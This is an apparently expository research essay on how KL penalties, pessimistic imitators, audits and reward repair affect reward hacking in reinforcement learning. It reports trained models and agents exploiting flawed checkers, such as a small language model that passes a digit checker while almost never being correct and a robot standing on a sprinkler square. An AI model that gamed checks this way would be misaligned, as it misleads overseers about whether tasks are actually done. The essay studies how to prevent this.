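The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show, while staying close to the imitator's policy. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple because it is optimal. In the theorem, that claim relies on the imitator including programs that search through possible policies, however long they take to run. A real network does a limited amount of computation per token and can't represent most such searches. It may also be more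 confident than a Bayesian in new situations, rightly or wrongly.

Cohen and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but argue that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to worry about better predictors. I put more weight on the experiment's narrower lesson about total KL divergence than on the theorem's numerical bound.

 

### An imitator that asks for help

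Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps every hypothesis about the trusted policy that still has substantial weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person instead of acting.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
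|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual action | 90% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Alternative | 10% | 14.9% | 18% | 10% |
| Dangerous action | 0% | 0.1% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would give the dangerous action some probability, which a KL-limited policy could then increase. Here, one plausible hypothesis gives the action zero probability, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference policy can take it.

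If the imitator's retained hypotheses include the true description of the trusted policy, the imitator π0 never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy τ does. Then KL(π‖π0) ≥ KL(π‖τ), so a policy π that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the trusted policy. This fixes the failure in the coin example.

Asking for help takes up human attention. An earlier theorem by Cohen and two co-authors shows that if you cube the probability of asking at each step, the sum over all time is finite. The probability therefore falls to zero, but it may fall slowly. If it fell like t^(−0.34), the agent would still ask about 14,000 times in its first million steps.

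Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real system. The threshold for keeping a hypothesis must also be smaller than the true hypothesis's initial weight, which is tiny if human behaviour takes a long program to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

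### When the reference already produces exploits

A reference policy can also contain the very exploits that designers want to avoid. Suppose a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The tilted solution multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, exp(1/β). For two accepted answers y and y′ to the same prompt,

π*(y)/π*(y′) = π0(y) exp(1/β) / ( π0(y′) exp(1/β) ) = π0(y)/π0(y′)

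The share of exploits among accepted answers is therefore the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

| Policy | Correct | Exploit | Rejected | Exploits among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.01% | 20% |

Training to this solution helps, because correct answers become four times as common. But so do exploits, and no penalty strength improves the mix.

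The share of accepted answers that are exploits can still rise when we pool several prompts. Suppose the reference answers an easy prompt correctly 80% of the time and never produces an exploit. On a hard prompt, it answers correctly 1% of the time and produces an exploit 1% of the time. Exploits then make up 1 in 82 accepted answers across both prompts. With a very weak penalty, the policy always gives an accepted answer to both prompts, and exploits make up a quarter of the total. The share for each prompt hasn't changed, but the hard prompt now supplies half of the accepted answers instead of about a fortieth.

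Real training can also change the share for a single prompt, because prompts share parameters, as Li and colleagues found with their small multiplication network. If the current pass rate is V, acceptance of a wrong answer on one problem pushes the network towards it with strength 1 − V, and rejection pushes back with strength V. Suppose the checker accepts the same wrong answer on a fraction u of problems, and the network gives that answer equally often on all of them. The net push from the other problems is then roughly

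u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

A wrong answer that passes on 60% of problems gains while the pass rate is 45% and loses once the pass rate exceeds 60%. This is only a rough guide, because Li and colleagues found that other effects of sharing parameters were about as large.

A KL penalty pulls the network back towards the reference policy's share of exploits, which can do harm. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a penalty removed most exploits and reached 97.8% accuracy. With β = 0.3, the exploit share stayed at its original level and accuracy was only 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the reference policy has a lower share of exploits than training without the penalty would reach.

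Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors. Final accuracy was 98.7% after a repair that removed one wrong answer that passed on every problem, and 90.9% after a repair that removed wrong answers that each passed on a single problem. At three times the learning rate, the gap averaged 38 percentage points. The network passed the checker at least 97% of the time in every case, so the reward did not reflect the difference. It is unknown whether this result carries over to language models, partly because the researchers had planted the wrong answers.

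### Limiting the amount of change but not its direction

Moya and colleagues show how much protection a KL penalty gives when a checker is wrong. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the penalised objective never falls below its starting value. Let p0 be the reference policy's pass rate. The pass rate can't exceed 1, so at every point in training

KL(π‖π0) ≤ (1 − p0)/β

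For the reference policy in the table above, p0 is 25%, so β = 0.5 limits the divergence to 1.5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the exploit rate can then change by at most 87 percentage points. At the ideal solution, it changes by 9 points.

A designer can't tell from either number whether exploits will become more or less common. If every accepted answer were relabelled, so that the correct ones became exploits and the exploits became correct, the checker would give the same rewards, and training would produce the same policies and logs. But an update that reduced exploits under the original labels would reduce correct answers under the new ones. Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method relying only on the checker's feedback can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers, even with more logging or a different penalty.

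The theorem covers every labelling that the checker allows, including absurd ones. Designers often know enough about a task to exclude many of these labellings, and a penalty may work well on a particular task. But they can't get that knowledge from the checker.

Moya and colleagues get it from audits, which establish whether an accepted answer is actually correct. Their method, projected audit correction, has three steps:

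1. Compute the change in the model's parameters that would most reduce the probability of audited exploits.
2. Remove the part of that change that would alter how fast the pass rate is rising.
3. Add the rest, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the normal training update.

The second step matters because correct answers and exploits share parameters, so lowering the probability of exploits can also lower that of correct answers. In a small simulation, the correction without this step initially lowered both probabilities. With the step, the pass rate rises as fast as before, so any probability that exploits lose goes to correct answers. This assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. The guarantee also requires audits that cover all the exploits the policy produces and a correction strong enough to outweigh the checker's push towards them.

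One test of the method used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint was an exploit. Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers.

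After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the checker on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on 2.2%. If it had started with the fine-tuning mixture on every prompt and reached the ideal KL-penalised solution, about half its accepted answers would have been correct. Projected audit correction raised correctness to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

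These are large improvements, but the task suits the method because it had one obvious exploit and a program could check each answer perfectly. Having people audit a quarter of all accepted answers would be expensive, and they might miss the same errors as the checker.

### When the reference is too weak

A harmless reference policy can still be a poor choice if it performs badly, because the trained policy must then move further from it to perform well, which leaves more room for exploitation. For example, if true reward is normally distributed under the reference, raising the average by five standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 12.5 nats. Within that limit, a policy could also produce on every attempt a fault that the reference produces once in about 270,000.

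Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe the same trade-off, in which a strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference's poor performance and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. They argue that when the reference performs poorly, probably no penalty strength gives near-optimal results.

In one example, a robot has to water all the tomatoes in a small grid. A sprinkler square makes every tomato look watered, and the proxy rewards the robot for standing there. The reference policy waters only three of the tomatoes. A robot that stays close to this policy leaves the others dry, while one that optimises the proxy without that constraint goes to the sprinkler.

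Their alternative uses the reference for comparison instead of as a limit. In each round, they train a policy on the current proxy without penalising distance from the reference, then ask whether a run from this policy or one from the reference is better. They use the answers to train a correction to the proxy. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better one's. This keeps the policy from learning to copy the reference.

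Suppose there are four options, and the proxy ranks A first and D second, while D is actually the best. The reference policy always picks C, which is better than A. One comparison between A and C lowers A's score, and the next policy picks D, so the reference helped find the best option even though it never picks D itself.

The method can also stop too soon. If the option the proxy ranks second is better than C but isn't the best, people will prefer it to C. The proxy already ranks it above C, so no further correction is made. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference, but they don't prove that it is optimal. Their proof assumes noiseless and exhaustive comparisons of a particular kind.

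They tested the method on the tomato grid and on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. The reference policies for traffic and glucose imitated only a few demonstrations. As a baseline, they trained policies on the original proxy reward with a penalty for differences from the reference policy in the states visited. They used the true reward to choose the baseline's settings, from 28 combinations in three of the environments, which gave it a considerable advantage.

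The repaired proxies led to better policies than this baseline did, and those policies beat the reference policy in all four environments. In every environment except traffic, the advantage over every competing method was statistically significant in at least one round. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialised network, so a reference can be useful for comparison even if it is a bad policy to stay close to.

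Each round needed many comparisons, with 361 in the grid and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The answers were simulated from the true reward, and people would find it harder to judge a complete run of a pandemic policy. In the glucose task, training for longer on the repaired proxy eventually made performance worse, so some errors remained in the proxy.

The method also has to run policies that exploit the proxy before anyone can correct it. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a hospital couldn't test insulin policies on patients this way.
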